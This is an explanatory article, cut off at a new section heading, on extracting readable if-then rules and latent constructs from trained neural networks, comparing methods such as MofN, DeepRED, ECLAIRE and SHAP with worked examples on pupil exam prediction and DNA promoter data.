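# Extracting knowledge from trained neural networks: rules, latent constructs and domain theory

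## What is stored in a trained network and what it means to extract it

Knowledge extraction turns a trained neural network into statements that a person can read, most often rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows". A neural network is a computer model that uses many adjustable numbers to turn inputs into an answer. For example, it might use a pupil's questionnaire answers and test scores to predict whether the pupil will pass an exam. The numbers are set by training on examples, and no programmer writes down the reasons for the answers. A network can therefore predict well even if nobody, including its makers, can say what the prediction depends on.

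*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first extraction method to 1988 and describes a run of papers in the 1990s, a decline, and a recent revival. Researchers can also put knowledge into a network before or during training. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies that combine deep networks with rules or other symbols. Of these, 79 extract symbols after training, 71 inject them during training, and 123 build neural and symbolic components into one system.

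### Units, weights and thresholds

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. The input layer holds the facts about a case, and the output layer holds the answer. The layers between them are called hidden because their values are intermediate results that appear in neither the data nor the answer. Each link between two units has a weight, a number that multiplies the value passing along it. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and compares the sum with a number called its threshold.

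The literature usually calls this number the bias, which can confuse readers because sign conventions differ. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, subtract the bias from the sum, so it works as a threshold. Much current software adds it instead, so a threshold of 3 appears as a bias of −3.

An activation function converts the difference between sum and threshold into the unit's own value, its activation. Towell and Shavlik used the logistic function:

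$$\text{activation} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(\text{weighted sum} - \text{threshold})}}$$

The activation is close to 1 when the sum is well above the threshold, in which case the unit is active, and close to 0 when the sum is well below it. The number s sets how steeply the activation changes between these values.

Training sets the weights and thresholds, which usually start as random numbers. The computer runs an example through the network and measures the error, which is the difference between the output and the known answer. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards from the error to find how much each weight and threshold contributed to it, and shifts each one slightly to reduce the error. This repeats over the whole set of examples, often many times.

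A trained network stores only its wiring and a list of numbers. Stan and colleagues call this knowledge distributed, because the network's behaviour depends on many parameters together. A single weight means little on its own. For example, a weight of 2 is enough to activate a unit with threshold 1, but not a unit with threshold 3 unless another link also contributes.

To turn weights into rules, Towell and Shavlik explicitly assume that every unit in the trained network is either almost fully active or almost fully inactive. Each link then delivers either its whole weight or nothing, depending on whether the unit it comes from is active. Understanding a unit therefore only requires finding the combinations of incoming weights that exceed its threshold. Each combination is the "if" part of a rule, and the "then" part is that the unit is active.

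### A small network

Suppose A, B, C and D are four yes/no facts about a pupil, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. Two hidden units, H1 and H2, connect these inputs to the output "pass".

| Unit | Incoming weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 2 on A, 2 on B | 3 |
| H2 | 0.1 on A, 2 on C, 2 on D | 1 |
| Pass | 3 on H1, 2 on H2 | 2.5 |

For a pupil with both A and B, the sum at H1 is 4, which exceeds 3, so H1 is active. With only one of them, the sum is 2 and H1 stays inactive. This gives the rule "if A and B, then H1 is active". It is a low-level rule, which specifies the observed inputs that make a hidden unit or the output active. An active H1 sends 3 to the output, more than the 2.5 needed, which gives the rule "if H1 is active, then pass". This is a high-level rule, which specifies how the prediction depends on hidden variables or concepts.

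Both readings treat the units as exact steps, but the same weights can give a different prediction with another activation function. With exact steps, a pupil with A, C and D but not B does not pass, because H1 contributes 0 to the output and H2 contributes 2. With the logistic function and s = 1, H1 has an activation of 0.27 and H2 one of 0.96, so the output receives 3 × 0.27 + 2 × 0.96, or about 2.7. That is above the threshold, and the prediction changes to "pass". Rules read off the weights would therefore misdescribe the logistic network. With s = 5, the activation of H1 falls below 0.01 and the two versions agree again about this pupil.

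Towell and Shavlik regard the assumption as not very restrictive because the activation function can be made steeper. In one step of their method, they set s to 5 or more and retrain the thresholds. This suited the networks of 1993, but many current networks use the rectified linear function in their hidden layers. It returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its output has no upper limit. Such a unit has no natural "on" value, and anyone who wants yes/no rules from it must first choose a cut-off. The pupil network does not have this problem because its units are exact step functions.

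Researchers tend to give names to hidden units. In the social sciences, a latent construct is a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and infer from things they can observe. A standard example is motivation. *Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining* (Hooshyar, Kikas and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 453 Estonian pupils, who in third grade had rated on a five-point scale how well statements such as "I put effort into learning because learning is fun" described them. The researchers infer the pupils' motivation from these ratings.

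In a network, a latent construct is a hidden variable that someone takes to represent a quantity such as motivation. Hooshyar and colleagues gave their network hidden units for motivation, cognition, metacognition (roughly, a pupil's knowledge and judgement of their own learning) and learnt knowledge, and trained it to predict results on a seventh-grade mathematics test. If A and B were two answers about wanting to learn, one could call H1 "motivation" too, but the name would not affect the arithmetic. Whether a unit represents what its name says is a question of construct validity, and one cannot answer it from the weights alone.

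### Accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility

A rule set extracted from a network is a second model, so it has its own accuracy as well as a fidelity to the network. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules give the same answer as the network, even if that answer is wrong.

Suppose a network correctly predicts whether a pupil will pass an exam for 80 pupils out of 100, and the rules extracted from it give the same answer as the network for 90. Because the answer is yes or no, exactly one of the two is right in each of the ten disagreements. If the network is right in all ten, the rules are right for 70 pupils; if it is wrong in all ten, they are right for 90. Rules can therefore predict exam results better than the network, but only by giving different answers, which makes them a less accurate description of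 it. Rules with perfect fidelity, meaning that they always agree with the network, would reproduce all twenty of its errors. Equal accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity, since a network and a rule set that are each right for 80 pupils may disagree on as many as 40 if their errors fall on different pupils. Fidelity is thus the first thing to check when the aim is to learn what the network does, though it compares only answers and does not show whether the rules follow the same inner steps.

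Comprehensibility is how well a person can understand the rules. El Mekkaoui and colleagues report that it is usually measured by size, meaning the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Towell and Shavlik tried a method that searches each unit for sets of links strong enough to activate it, and they set its limits so that it produced about 300 rules on each of two molecular biology problems. They note that higher fidelity to the network generally requires many more rules. The errors come mostly from weak links that the rules leave out. One link of weight 0.1 cannot push a unit over a threshold of 1, but eleven together can, and a rule set that lists every such combination soon becomes as hard to read as the weights. M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of N listed conditions are true, shorten some of these lists.

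Size is still a crude measure of understandability. Stan and colleagues point out that symbolic form alone does not make an explanation understandable, and that the logical layout, grouping and names of the conditions matter too. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) gives size almost no weight. It defines interpretability as the ability to give explanations in understandable terms, and so accepts the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, even though a developer might find it overwhelming. By that definition, 300 rules about named facts would also be interpretable, though a teacher advising one pupil would probably disagree.

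### Reading the weights or querying the network

The standard classification of extraction methods comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). Its dimensions include the form of the rules, their quality, the computation needed to extract them, and translucency, which is how much of the network's internal structure a method uses. Later surveys have used translucency the most.

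Decompositional extraction uses the weights or activations inside the network. It produces rules for each hidden and output unit and then chains them, as in the steps from A and B to H1 and from H1 to "pass".

Pedagogical extraction treats the network as a black box. It feeds the network cases, records the outputs and fits rules to these input-output pairs. A plainer name for the result is "surrogate rules". The pupil network takes four yes/no facts, so there are only 16 possible pupils and a method can try them all. With forty facts there would be about a trillion, and a method would have to work from a sample.

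Mixed methods, which the literature calls eclectic, examine the hidden units but deliver rules that lead straight from inputs to outputs.

A pedagogical method works on any network, whatever its activation function, but its rules mention only inputs and answers, never H1. Such surrogate rules alone therefore cannot show whether a network has formed something like motivation, even at perfect fidelity. A decompositional method can state what H1 depends on and what depends on H1, but according to El Mekkaoui and colleagues it assumes that the activations are discrete after training, which is the step assumption again.

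### Feature attribution

Many people who ask for an explanation of a prediction today receive a list of the inputs with a score for each, rather than rules. This is called feature attribution, and its two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The inputs are the players and the prediction is the payoff. One starts from a baseline prediction with no inputs known, adds the inputs one at a time, notes how far the prediction moves at each addition, and averages over all possible orders. For input j among a set D of d inputs, the score is

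$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The baseline and the scores add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores has this property together with two other reasonable ones, but, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses, the proof takes v as given. Somebody still has to decide what value stands in for an input that is "not known", and the scores depend on that decision.

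LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), produces a similar list of scores by a different method. It collects the model's predictions for cases close to the one being explained and fits a simple model to them. When the simple model is linear, its coefficients are the scores.

Such a list can fail to distinguish "A and B" from "A or B". The unit H1 alone is an example, for a pupil with both A and B and with "no" standing in for an unknown input. With a threshold of 3, H1 needs both facts, so the first input to arrive changes nothing and the second moves the activation from 0 to 1. Averaged over the two possible orders, each input scores one half. If the threshold is lowered to 1, either fact suffices, so the first input makes the whole difference and the second makes none. The average is again one half for each input.

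Scores for other pupils would distinguish those two rules, but scores for any number of pupils would not reveal the hidden variables, because the formula contains only inputs and predictions. Two networks that give the same prediction for every combination of inputs have the same SHAP values, even if one combines A and B in a hidden unit and the other has no hidden units. Pinto, Paquette and Bosch (2024), in *Intrinsically interpretable artificial neural networks for learner modeling*, observe that most methods applied after training use only inputs and outputs.

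Hooshyar and colleagues also trained an ordinary deep network on the Estonian data and applied SHAP to it. For one pupil whom the network correctly classed as a high performer, the largest SHAP scores were +0.13 for gender, +0.10 for valuing rehearsal as a way to memorise and +0.08 for autonomous motivation. Autonomous motivation is an input here, calculated from two questionnaire items. The SHAP scores are equally compatible with a network that merges all the motivational answers into one hidden variable and with one that uses each answer separately, though a reader could easily assume the first.

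*Augmenting deep neural networks with symbolic knowledge* (Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang, 2023) directly contrasts the two kinds of output in a study of 427 players of a game that teaches computational thinking, the skills behind writing a program. In the game, a mouse collects cheese in a maze. A plain network classed one low performer as high, and LIME gave a weight of +0.465 to the number of small pieces of cheese collected and −0.581 to collisions with walls. The researchers built a theory of the subject into another network and extracted a rule for the final score from it. The rule's conditions were five hidden variables. The researchers had named two of them beforehand, "concepts" and "skills", and the other three were unnamed.

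The study presents this as an advantage of extraction over LIME, and it is one in terms of the form of the explanation. The comparison is a less clean test of the methods, because LIME explained the networks trained on data alone, while the rules came from the network with the built-in theory. LIME would still have returned a list of inputs if applied to the network with the theory. The study did not test whether rules from the networks trained on data alone would have contained anything as recognisable as "skills".

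## Low-level rules: how hidden units depend on the inputs

One can find the low-level rules of the pupil network's hidden units by eye, because H1 has only two incoming links and H2 only three. In networks built for real problems, a unit may have dozens or hundreds of incoming links, so finding its rules becomes a search problem.

### Subset search

One of the oldest methods, which Towell and Shavlik call the subset method, goes through combinations of a unit's incoming links, starting with single links, then pairs, then triples, and so on. If the weights in a combination add up to more than the unit's threshold, the combination becomes a rule. At the end, the method deletes every rule that only adds conditions to a shorter one.

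At H1, the links from A and B exceed the threshold only together, so the search returns the rule "if A and B, then H1 is active". H2 has a threshold of 1. The link from A contributes 0.1 and the links from C and D contribute 2 each, so the search returns "if C, then H2 is active" and "if D, then H2 is active". Four larger combinations also exceed the threshold, but the program deletes them because each contains C or D.

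Negative weights need extra care because a rule must hold for any values of the inputs it doesn't mention. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 3, weights of 2 on the inputs P, Q and R, and a weight of −2 on S. P and Q together contribute 4, but an active S reduces the sum to 2. A rule with P and Q therefore needs one more condition, either R or the absence of S. The search returns four rules for this unit: "P, Q and R", "P, Q and not S", "P, R and not S", and "Q, R and not S".

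A unit with n incoming links has 2ⁿ combinations of links to search, or about a thousand for 10 links, a million for 20 and a billion for 30. The list of rules can grow almost as fast as the search, so faster computers don't solve the problem. For example, if a unit has 20 equal weights and any ten are enough to activate it, there are 184,756 sets of ten, and each gives a rule that no other makes redundant.

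Researchers therefore limited the search. Towell and Shavlik report that Saito and Nakano (1988) allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of the 23 output units. This limit also misses any rule that needs five conditions. On one of their own problems, Towell and Shavlik estimated that the lowest safe limit could require checking more than 100,000 sets, so they limited the number of rules instead.

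### The MofN method

Long lists of rules often repeat one pattern. For example, the four rules for P, Q, R and S amount to "at least 3 of {P, Q, R, not S}". Patterns like this led Towell and Shavlik to develop MofN, a six-step method that looks for M-of-N rules directly. It treats links of similar weight as interchangeable, so only the number of active links in a group matters. Twenty equal links then give 21 possible counts instead of about a million combinations.

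1. Cluster the links into each hidden and output unit by weight. Every link starts as a group of its own, and the program keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Eliminate groups that have no bearing on whether the unit is active. The program first compares the most that a group could add with the sums that the other links can reach. It then runs the training examples through the network, sets the contribution of each group to zero in turn, and keeps the group only if this switches the unit on or off for at least one example.
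4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds with the steeper activation function. This repairs damage from the averaging. Suppose four links have weights of 5.0, 5.0, 5.2 and 5.2, and the threshold is 10.1. Before averaging, the two weaker links give 10.0 and leave the unit inactive. After averaging, any two links give 10.2 and activate it.
5. Extract one rule per unit, which makes the unit active if the weighted count of true conditions exceeds the threshold.
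6. Simplify the rule by listing the counts that exceed the threshold, so that the weights disappear. If this would take more than five rules, the weighted rule stays as it is.

Both weights at H1 are 2, so the links form one group and there is nothing to eliminate. The extracted rule is that H1 is active if 2 times the number of true conditions in {A, B} exceeds 3. One true condition gives 2 and two give 4, so the rule simplifies to "2 of {A, B}", which is the same as "A and B".

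At H2, the link from A forms one group and the links from C and D another. C and D can produce sums of 0, 2 or 4, and adding A's 0.1 never moves a sum across the threshold of 1. The program therefore drops the link from A, and the rule becomes "1 of {C, D}", which means "C or D". Both results match those of the subset search.

Simplification involves more work for a rule that Towell and Shavlik use as an illustration (its letters have nothing to do with the pupils):

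$$10.0 < 5.1 \times \text{number true of } \{B, C, D, E\} + 3.5 \times \text{number true of } \{X, Y, Z\}$$

Since only the counts matter, a small table covers the cases. Each entry is the weighted sum, and the unit is active where the sum is above 10.

| True among B, C, D, E | None of X, Y, Z | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 12.1 | 15.6 |
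| 2 | 10.2 | 13.7 | 17.2 | 20.7 |

Three or four true conditions among B, C, D and E give larger sums still. The table therefore reduces to three rules for when the unit is active:

- at least 2 of {B, C, D, E}
- at least 1 of {B, C, D, E} and at least 2 of {X, Y, Z}
- X, Y and Z.

A subset search would need 19 rules for the same unit: six for the first line, twelve for the second and one for the third. But the first line, "at least 2 of {B, C, D, E}", doesn't show that two of these conditions together exceed the threshold by only 0.2. If step 4 had set the threshold at 10.3, no pair would be enough by itself.

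### Building a network from a theory

MofN needs weights that already fall into loose groups. Towell and Shavlik found that training tends to produce such groups in networks that start from a domain theory. They build these networks with a program called KBANN ("knowledge-based artificial neural network"), and they list the need for such a network as a limitation of MofN.

KBANN takes a list of if-then rules and turns every condition and every conclusion into a unit. It links each condition to its conclusion with a large weight, which is positive if the condition must be true and negative if it must be false. Suppose a theory of the pupils contains the rule "if A and B, then the pupil is motivated". Weights of 4 on both links and a threshold of 6 would reproduce it, since both facts together give 8 and one alone gives 4. If the theory has several rules for one conclusion, KBANN adds units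 so that any one rule is enough.

KBANN also adds links with small weights that correspond to nothing in the theory. Backpropagation can strengthen these links and weaken the ones with large weights to fit the training examples, so the theory doesn't have to be complete or even correct. After training, MofN turns the network back into rules, which one can compare with the original rules.

Besides assuming that units are either on or off, Towell and Shavlik assume that training does not significantly change what a unit means. This second assumption matters because the names in the extracted rules come from the original theory, so a unit that started out as "motivated" keeps that label however its weights change.

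Towell and Shavlik inspected their trained networks and found that the units' meanings "usually are quite stable", but they mention work by Sutton (1986) that casts doubt on whether this holds in general. They expect trouble when the theory lacks a concept that the examples require, because training then changes an existing unit to represent it. If exam results depended heavily on sleep and the theory had no unit for it, the "motivated" unit might come to respond to answers about bedtime, but the extracted rule would still have "motivated" as its conclusion.

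### Two tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology, for which they had an approximate theory and a set of classified examples. DNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, written A, G, T and C. A promoter is a short stretch of DNA where the enzyme RNA polymerase binds to start reading a gene. The promoter data consisted of 106 sequences of 57 nucleotides, half of them promoters. Each position had four input units, one for each nucleotide, for a total of 228.

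Towell and Shavlik took the 14 rules of the starting theory from the biological literature. The rules require the enzyme to make contact at two sites, about 35 and 10 nucleotides before the start of the gene, and the DNA helix to have a suitable twist, called conformation in the theory. The theory rejected every sequence, so it missed all 53 promoters but was still right in half of all cases.

The theory failed because its rules require all of the most common nucleotides at certain positions, and none of these nucleotides appears at its position in every promoter. Towell and Shavlik put the probability of some of the most reliable ones at about 0.85 each. If three such nucleotides occurred independently, only 61% of promoters would have all three. The theory also required matches at the other site and the right conformation.

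The other problem was finding splice junctions, the borders of the stretches that cells cut out when they make a protein. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 randomly chosen examples out of 3,190. Each example was a sequence that had one of two kinds of border at its centre, or neither. The starting theory, 21 rules from textbooks, classified 61% of the examples correctly, again mostly by labelling them as having neither. It found 40% of the borders of one kind and 3% of the other.

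Towell and Shavlik repeatedly trained on nine tenths of the examples and tested on the remaining tenth. On the test examples, the MofN rules were about as accurate as the networks, with no statistically significant difference on either problem. On promoters, they were significantly more accurate than the rules from subset search and those from three programs that learn or revise rules without a network. On splice junctions, they were much more accurate than the rules from subset search, but about as accurate as those from the two non-network programs that could handle the problem.

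Fidelity, which Towell and Shavlik measured on the training examples, depended greatly on whether the network was right:

| Problem | Method | Agreement overall | Where the network was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters | Subset search | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Splice junctions | Subset search | 86% | 87% | 38% |

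(An average of 98% and 10% cannot be 99%, so at least one of the figures in the first row must be slightly off.)

The overall figures look good because a trained network makes few errors on its own training examples. The splice-junction row for MofN is consistent with a network error rate of about 3%. The rules agreed with that network 93% of the time but reproduced fewer than a third of its errors. On promoters, where the answer is yes or no, the MofN rules were correct in nine out of ten cases that the network got wrong.

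Towell and Shavlik think that the rules do well on new examples because extraction removes weak links, some of which only fit accidental features of the training examples. Two of their observations support this. The rules lost less accuracy than the networks did between training and test examples. The MofN rules for promoters had also beaten the networks in earlier tests, but this advantage vanished once Towell and Shavlik changed the training to reduce overfitting. Removing weak links helps if one wants accurate rules, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know why the network makes a particular mistake, since the removed links may have caused it.

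The refined promoter rules partly confirmed the biological theory built into the network. They kept both contact sites and most of the nucleotides the theory had named, but no longer required a perfect match. In one rule for the site at 35 nucleotides, each match to the pattern TTGAT adds 4.0, each match to a helpful second pattern adds 1.5, and each match to an unfavourable pattern subtracts 1.5. The total must exceed 10, so three of the five possible matches to TTGAT, which add 12, are enough even with one unfavourable nucleotide.

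Some rules also show where a change in the sequence does damage. In a rule for the site at 10 nucleotides, a T at one position strongly favours a promoter, while a C or G there prevents the rule from ever applying. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky" but far easier to understand than the 3,000 links they came from. They also note that the rules can be rewritten in a form close to the weight matrices biologists already use.

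The rules about conformation disappeared completely. Towell and Shavlik conclude that nucleotides outside the two contact sites matter less than the conformation hypothesis suggests. One of the programs without a network also dropped these rules, and another seldom used them, so the result is probably not specific to MofN. But all of these programs learned from the same 106 sequences, and the examples without promoters all came from one fragment of viral DNA about 1,500 nucleotides long. Conformation could matter in a living cell even if it doesn't help separate these two sets of sequences.

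Nobody knows the full correct theory of promoters, so Towell and Shavlik also ran tests on two artificial problems whose correct rules are known. Each problem has 432 imaginary figures with six features, such as head shape and jacket colour, and a rule that decides which figures belong to a class. Towell and Shavlik damaged the rule in various ways, built a network from the damaged version and trained it on examples. On the easier problem, MofN recovered the original rules after four of the five kinds of damage. After the fifth, its rules included some useless conditions.

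In the harder problem, a figure belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions are true. The extracted rules were correct whenever MofN learned the problem, but after seven of the 15 kinds of damage the network could not learn even its training examples. Swapping one necessary condition for an irrelevant one was enough to cause this failure. An ordinary network with random starting weights reliably learned the problem from 47% of the examples, so starting from a nearly correct theory can be worse than starting from none.

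### Rules through several layers

In a network with one hidden layer, low-level rules describe the hidden units directly in terms of the inputs. With more layers, the conditions in a rule often refer to other hidden units, so one has to follow the rules back layer by layer to reach the inputs. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) automated this by extending an earlier method for networks with one hidden layer.

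DeepRED runs the training examples through the network, records the activation of every hidden unit, and fits decision trees to these activations rather than adding up weights. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "is the activation of h2 above 0.5?", that ends in an answer, and each path through it is a rule. DeepRED first predicts the output from the last hidden layer. Then, for each condition in the resulting rules, it fits a new tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds. It repeats this step down to the inputs. A tree can place its cut-off anywhere, so the units don't have to be nearly on or off.

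Finally, DeepRED removes the hidden units from the rules by replacing each condition with the rules that lead to it. This step can greatly increase the number of rules. Suppose a rule has three conditions and the layer below has four rules for each of them. Choosing one rule per condition gives 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, combined rules. If each of the lower rules has two conditions, the combined rules have six each. Replacing those in the same way would turn each of the 64 rules into 4,096, or 262,144 in total. DeepRED deletes contradictory rules and redundant conditions along the way, but this doesn't always keep the rule set manageable. Zilke and colleagues had to abort about 46% of 141 runs on five networks, mostly because the program exceeded its memory limit of 10,000 megabytes.

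One of the networks used to test DeepRED decides whether an odd number of its eight inputs are active. Using 150 of the 256 possible cases, DeepRED extracted rules that agreed perfectly with the network. A decision tree trained only on the network's answers, the general approach of methods such as TREPAN, did no better than chance on new cases, so looking inside the network clearly helped in this experiment.

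The perfect rule set, however, had 128 rules with eight conditions each, and no shorter list of ordinary if-then rules about the eight inputs exists. The description could be much shorter if it named intermediate results. One can compare the inputs in pairs, then compare the four results in pairs, and then compare the last two. Each of these seven comparisons needs two rules with two conditions ("the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first"), so fourteen short rules would replace the 128 long ones. Much of the length of a merged rule set thus comes from leaving out the hidden variables.

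*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, a method that avoids the multiplication of rules. ECLAIRE fits rules from each hidden layer directly to the network's answers. For each of these rules, it then fits rules that predict from the inputs whether the whole "if" part is true. If two hidden-layer rules lead to ten and twenty input rules, the total is thirty. DeepRED would treat each condition in the "if" part separately and combine the results.

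Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with an updated version of DeepRED. The table gives averages over five runs for three of their tasks. One task is artificial. Each case has ten numbers, and the answer depends on whether exactly one of the first two is above one half. The other two tasks are predicting a subtype of breast cancer from gene activity and recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet.

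| Task | Network accuracy | Method | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 96.6% | DeepRED | 87.3% | 88.1% | 9,150 |
| Artificial | 96.6% | ECLAIRE | 91.8% | 91.4% | 87 |
| Breast cancer | 97.9% | DeepRED | 92.0% | 92.3% | 4,141 |
| Breast cancer | 97.9% | ECLAIRE | 94.1% | 94.7% | 48 |
| Letters | 95% | DeepRED | 4.1% | 4.1% | 16,203 |
| Letters | 95% | ECLAIRE | 55.7% | 55.7% | 1,219 |

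DeepRED's rule counts varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 16,000 on the artificial task, so the averages are only a rough guide. ECLAIRE did better than DeepRED on all three tasks and needed far fewer rules. On letters, though, its accuracy was almost 40 percentage points below the network's, and rules fitted only to the network's answers did slightly better, with an accuracy of 60.8%.

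Many of DeepRED's rules for the artificial task also had conditions on the eight irrelevant numbers, which seldom appeared in ECLAIRE's rules. In *CGXplain*, Hemker, Shams and Jamnik raise the general problem that even rules extracted using a network's internals may not depend on the same variables as the network.

ECLAIRE's economy has a drawback for anyone interested in latent constructs. It uses the hidden layers to guide its search for rules, but the final rules map inputs directly to outputs and don't include any hidden units.

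In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) describe hidden units one by one, without merging anything. They sort each unit's n incoming links by the size of their weights and consider only M-of-N rules about the strongest link, the two strongest, the three strongest and so on. This reduces the search from 2ⁿ combinations to roughly n² candidates. The shortcut finds the best M-of-N rule if the inputs can take all combinations of values, but may miss it if some inputs are strongly correlated.

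Their program then weighs a rule's errors against its complexity, which is the number of conditions it would have if one wrote out every combination. For one unit in a network that classifies pictures of clothes, the most accurate rule was 5-of-13, which stands for 1,287 combinations of five conditions. A 3-of-4 rule, which stands for four combinations, made about 1.7 times as many errors, and a rule with a single condition made about five times as many.

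Odense and d'Avila Garcez found that the difficulty of extracting rules varies greatly between layers. In two networks that read handwritten digits, they could find no rules that were both simple and accurate for many of the hidden units, but they did find such rules for the output units. Some of these used only three of the 128 hidden units as conditions and agreed with the network in over 99% of cases. In a third network, whose first layers they had trained separately, no rule of any length described the output units accurately. They suspect that many hidden units receive many inputs that are individually too weak to appear in a rule but together strong enough to change the result, which is the problem of weak links on a larger scale.

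They also trained a network with 25 hidden units on promoter data, and their rules predicted the states of its hidden units correctly about 89% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 99% that Towell and Shavlik report, which measures how often a complete rule set gives the same final answer as the network. Towell and Shavlik also had the advantage of a network built from a theory. Retraining a network can also make rules easier to extract, as in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* by González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz. The rules then describe the retrained network, though someone may have wanted to understand the original.

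Odense and d'Avila Garcez fed each rule the true activations from the layer below, so errors could not build up from layer to layer as they do in a complete chain. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) extracts such a chain and keeps the hidden units in it. Like DeepRED, it fits decision trees from the top layer down, but it skips the merging. The result is a program for answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver works out what follows from a set of rules. The program's length grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but Trieu and Son admit that the whole program may be hard to read.

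They illustrate the system with a small network that decides whether two yes/no inputs differ. It has two hidden layers, with four and two units, but the rules use only one unit from each. From the output down, the chain is as follows:

- The answer is "same" if the unit in the second hidden layer is at or below −0.372, and "different" otherwise.
- That unit is at or below −0.372 if the unit in the first hidden layer is either at or below 0.223 or above 0.746.
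- The first-layer unit is at or below 0.223 if both inputs are "no", and above 0.746 if both are "yes".

The unit in the first layer has three states: low values mean that both inputs are "no", high values mean that both are "yes", and values in between mean that the inputs differ. A method that assumed on/off units would have missed this distinction, and it would be hard to find a single name for the unit.

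Trieu and Son tested the system on artificial data only. On a task also used in the ECLAIRE experiments, five networks with a single hidden layer were right in 95.1% to 96.3% of cases and the rules in 92.6% to 94.0%. On a harder task, in which the answer depends on three of the ten numbers, the networks reached 90.3% to 92.3% and the rules only 80.7% to 83.4%. One more relevant input thus increased the loss from about two percentage points to about nine. The rules were still much better than a decision tree learned directly from the data, which got 52.3% on the harder task.

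It is less certain how faithful the rules are to the networks. Trieu and Son use "fidelity" to mean a comparison of the rules' accuracy with the network's, which does not show how often the two give the same answer. The trees for the top layer also learn from the correct answers in the training data, whereas ECLAIRE uses the network's answers. These trees are therefore not trained to reproduce the network's errors, so the system could well have the weakness that Towell and Shavlik measured in 1993.

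Because the hidden units stay in the program, Trieu and Son can also look for the ones that matter. They score each unit by multiplying the number of times it appears as a condition by the number of times it appears as a conclusion. In a network with 128 hidden units for the harder task, a small minority of units had most of the total score. Trieu and Son then trained a new network with only ten hidden units, and it was right in 92.1% of cases, compared with 91.9% for the large one, so ten units are evidently enough for the task. This doesn't show whether the large network depended on its highest-scoring units. Testing that would require changing those units and seeing whether the predictions change.

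## High-level rules: how the prediction depends on hidden constructs

The pupil network's high-level rule is "if H1 is active, then pass". The rule leaves out H2, even though H2 has two fifths of the total weight on the output, because H1 reaches the output's threshold without help and H2 cannot reach it alone. H2 never changes the answer, so anyone judging H2 by its weight would overestimate its importance.

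A hidden construct drives a prediction if changing the construct, while holding the other hidden variables fixed, changes the prediction. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention. Many claims that a construct is "important" are based on other measures, which are easier to obtain but can contradict the result of an intervention.

### Four measures of influence

The simplest measure is the weight on the link from the construct to the output. A second is activity, the share of cases in which the construct is active. An intervention on a single case shows whether the answer for that case changes. Repeating the intervention over many cases gives the average effect:

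$$\text{average effect of } H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f_i(H \text{ on}) - f_i(H \text{ off})\bigr]$$

where n is the number of cases and f is 1 if the network's answer for case i is "pass" and 0 otherwise. For the pupil network, with each of the 16 possible pupils counted once, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 2 |
| Pupils for whom the unit is active | 4 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
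| Pupils whose result changes when the unit switches | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Average effect | 1 | 0 |

Some methods rank units by weight times activity. Here the products are 0.75 for H1 and 1.5 for H2, so H2 ranks first even though it never matters.

How much a weight matters depends on the output's threshold. In the next table, the weights stay at 3 and 2 and only the threshold changes.

| Output threshold | Rule for "pass" | Results that H1 can change | Results that H2 can change |
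|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | H1 or H2 | 4 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| 2.5 | H1 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 4 | H1 and H2 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

With a threshold of 1.5, H2 matters for three times as many pupils as H1 despite its smaller weight. Changing one unit at a time can also mislead in this version of the network. A pupil with A, B and C activates both hidden units and still passes if either one is switched off, but fails if both are. Someone who tested the units separately would conclude that neither affects this pupil's result.

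Averages can hide an effect too. Suppose a pupil passes if exactly one of two hidden units is active, and the second unit is active for half the pupils. Switching on the first unit then changes every result, but the average effect is zero because half the pupils go from fail to pass and the other half from pass to fail.

### Rules from a programming game

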